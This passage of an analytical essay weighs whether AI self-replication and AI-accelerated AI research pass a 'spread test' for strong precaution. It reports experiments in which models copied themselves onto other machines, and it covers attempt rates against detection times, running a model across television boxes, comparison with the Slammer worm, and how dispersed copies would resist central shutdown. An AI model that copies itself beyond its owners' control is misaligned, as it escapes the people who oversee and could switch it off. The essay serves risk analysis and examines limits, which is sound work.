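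Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The separate server supports part of this criticism, because switching it off would have ended the spread. Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on what would happen outside the laboratory. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they expect these models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which would remove the need for the server. But they base that date on general ability, and a model can improve on general tests without becoming equally good at this task.

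### Off switches, hardware and borders

Unlike a mirror bacterium, an AI runs on computers that people can turn off. A company that finds an unauthorised copy in its own data centre can cut the power, and a cloud provider can close thousands of accounts at once. This works well while the copies depend on a few owners. If copies were running on hijacked machines in many countries, nobody could shut them all down centrally, so each owner would have to act separately or a network operator would have to block the traffic between the machines.

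Speed also favours the copies. Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour would have 240 attempts in that time, so a success rate of less than half a percent would be enough for it to replace itself. No plant or animal disease can cross the Atlantic in an hour unless a host carries it. But defenders can also send a software repair across the world in minutes, which they can't do for an immune system or a forest.

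Hardware is a firmer limit at present. The larger Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, which would take about 15 minutes to send over a fast office connection, and the target must have processors that few machines on the internet have. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security expert Watkins says that moving a full model is very different from copying a small worm, and that the most capable systems currently need too many resources to replicate themselves. Large transfers can also attract attention, though less at companies that move AI models every day.

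A model can run on cheap devices instead of special processors, but much more slowly. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, which produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) reports that setting up the software on one new device would take 71 to 150 hours. Suppose that each of the 15 boxes has a 2 percent chance per day of being unplugged and that losing any one of them stops the model. The chance that all 15 keep running until the setup is finished is then about 40 percent if it takes 71 hours and 15 percent if it takes 150. A better design could replace lost boxes, but it would need spare boxes and more communication between them.

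The same article estimates that two million such devices have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a processor common in AI data centres. At the prices Air's team quotes, anyone could rent 40 H100s for roughly $2,400 to $3,800 a day. Two million devices could hold more than 130,000 copies of the model, with each copy spread across 15 devices, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what they could do. Such a population would be hard to remove and might be useful to criminals, but its limited computing power would make it poorly suited to outthinking people.

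This limit is weakening because small models are improving quickly. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs one processor, copied itself more often than the larger Qwen model, which needs two. The evidence indicates that AI systems can copy themselves under favourable conditions, but nobody has shown that they can do so often enough on defended machines for their numbers to grow.

### Computer worms

Ordinary computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers without human input, easily meet the branching condition. In January 2003, the 376-byte Slammer worm at first doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It disabled cash machines and disrupted airline ticketing. Administrators blocked its traffic and repaired the flaw it used, and the outbreak ended without lasting damage to the world.

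Networked computers pass the spread test, but hardly anyone thinks governments should have restricted them decades ago. As with antibiotics, then, passing the test is not enough to justify strong precaution against ruin. The test shows that a harm could spread beyond where it started, but not how much damage each copy does or whether people could stop it.

Slammer was easy to stop because it could exploit only one flaw. Once administrators had repaired enough machines, each copy produced fewer than one new copy on average. An AI worm could look for another flaw, and Zhou and Freeman stress that it could also work out how to run on unfamiliar devices. Repairing one flaw would lower its success rate, but not to zero. This is a reason to worry more about an AI worm than about Slammer, but it has to be weighed against the AI worm's size. The larger Qwen model is about 300 million times as large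 as Slammer, and the models best able to adapt are usually the hardest to run on stolen hardware.

An unstoppable AI worm would threaten civilisation only if its copies also had harmful aims, whether from a criminal's instructions or from faulty training, and enough ability to carry them out. A worm that infected television boxes and did nothing else would be an expensive nuisance. Self-copying makes harmful aims more dangerous because shutting down the original system would leave the copies running.

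### Research that speeds itself up

AI could also amplify itself without making copies, by helping to build better AI. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability multiplies the speed of research by m, but that the next doubling requires d times as much research as the last, because the easier discoveries come first. Each doubling then takes d/m times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if m is greater than d.

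The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| Doubling | m = 1.5, d = 1.25 | m = d | m = 1.25, d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 5th | 5.8 | 12 | 25 |
| 10th | 2.3 | 12 | 62 |

AI helps with research in all three columns, but progress accelerates only in the first. In that column, an endless series of doublings would take six years in total. This is impossible, so something must eventually lower m or raise d.

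The most obvious limit on AI amplifying itself is work that it can't speed up. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, making the other half ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Without more chips, the project could go at most twice as fast, even if the other half took no time at all. If waiting takes up a fifth of the time, the limit is a factor of 5. AI might relax these limits by choosing better experiments or making each one use less compute, but it can't remove them just by writing code faster.

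METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the central estimate of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

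METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, instead of 1.9 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

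The finding is important, but it does not establish that m is greater than d. If a company gave its engineers much better tools just once, its pace would also double, and could then level off or fall as problems became harder. To detect the feedback, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising as each new model was put to use. The measurements also concern tasks with clear answers. If AI became excellent at those but remained weak at inventing new methods, the supply of new ideas would limit the pace.

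Figures on code suggest that something already limits how much AI can speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Yet the company's overall pace only roughly doubled, and not all of that was due to AI. Having AI write most of the code does not speed up research in proportion, because people still have to decide what to build and wait to find out whether it works.

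In a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR also judged the risk from those models to be low, which is compatible with a crossing because the threshold is meant to give notice before the danger arrives. But if the models had crossed it, the company may have had less time to prepare than it believed.

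Other technologies have also helped improve or supply themselves. Early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that produced their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design faster computers. Neither process escaped human control, since people had to build and pay for every new generation. The same is still true of AI, because companies decide which models to train and depend on chip factories that take years to build. AI research today amplifies itself only with a great deal of further human action, so it does not yet pass the spread test. It would come much closer if progress kept accelerating at a laboratory whose staff and stock of chips had stopped growing.
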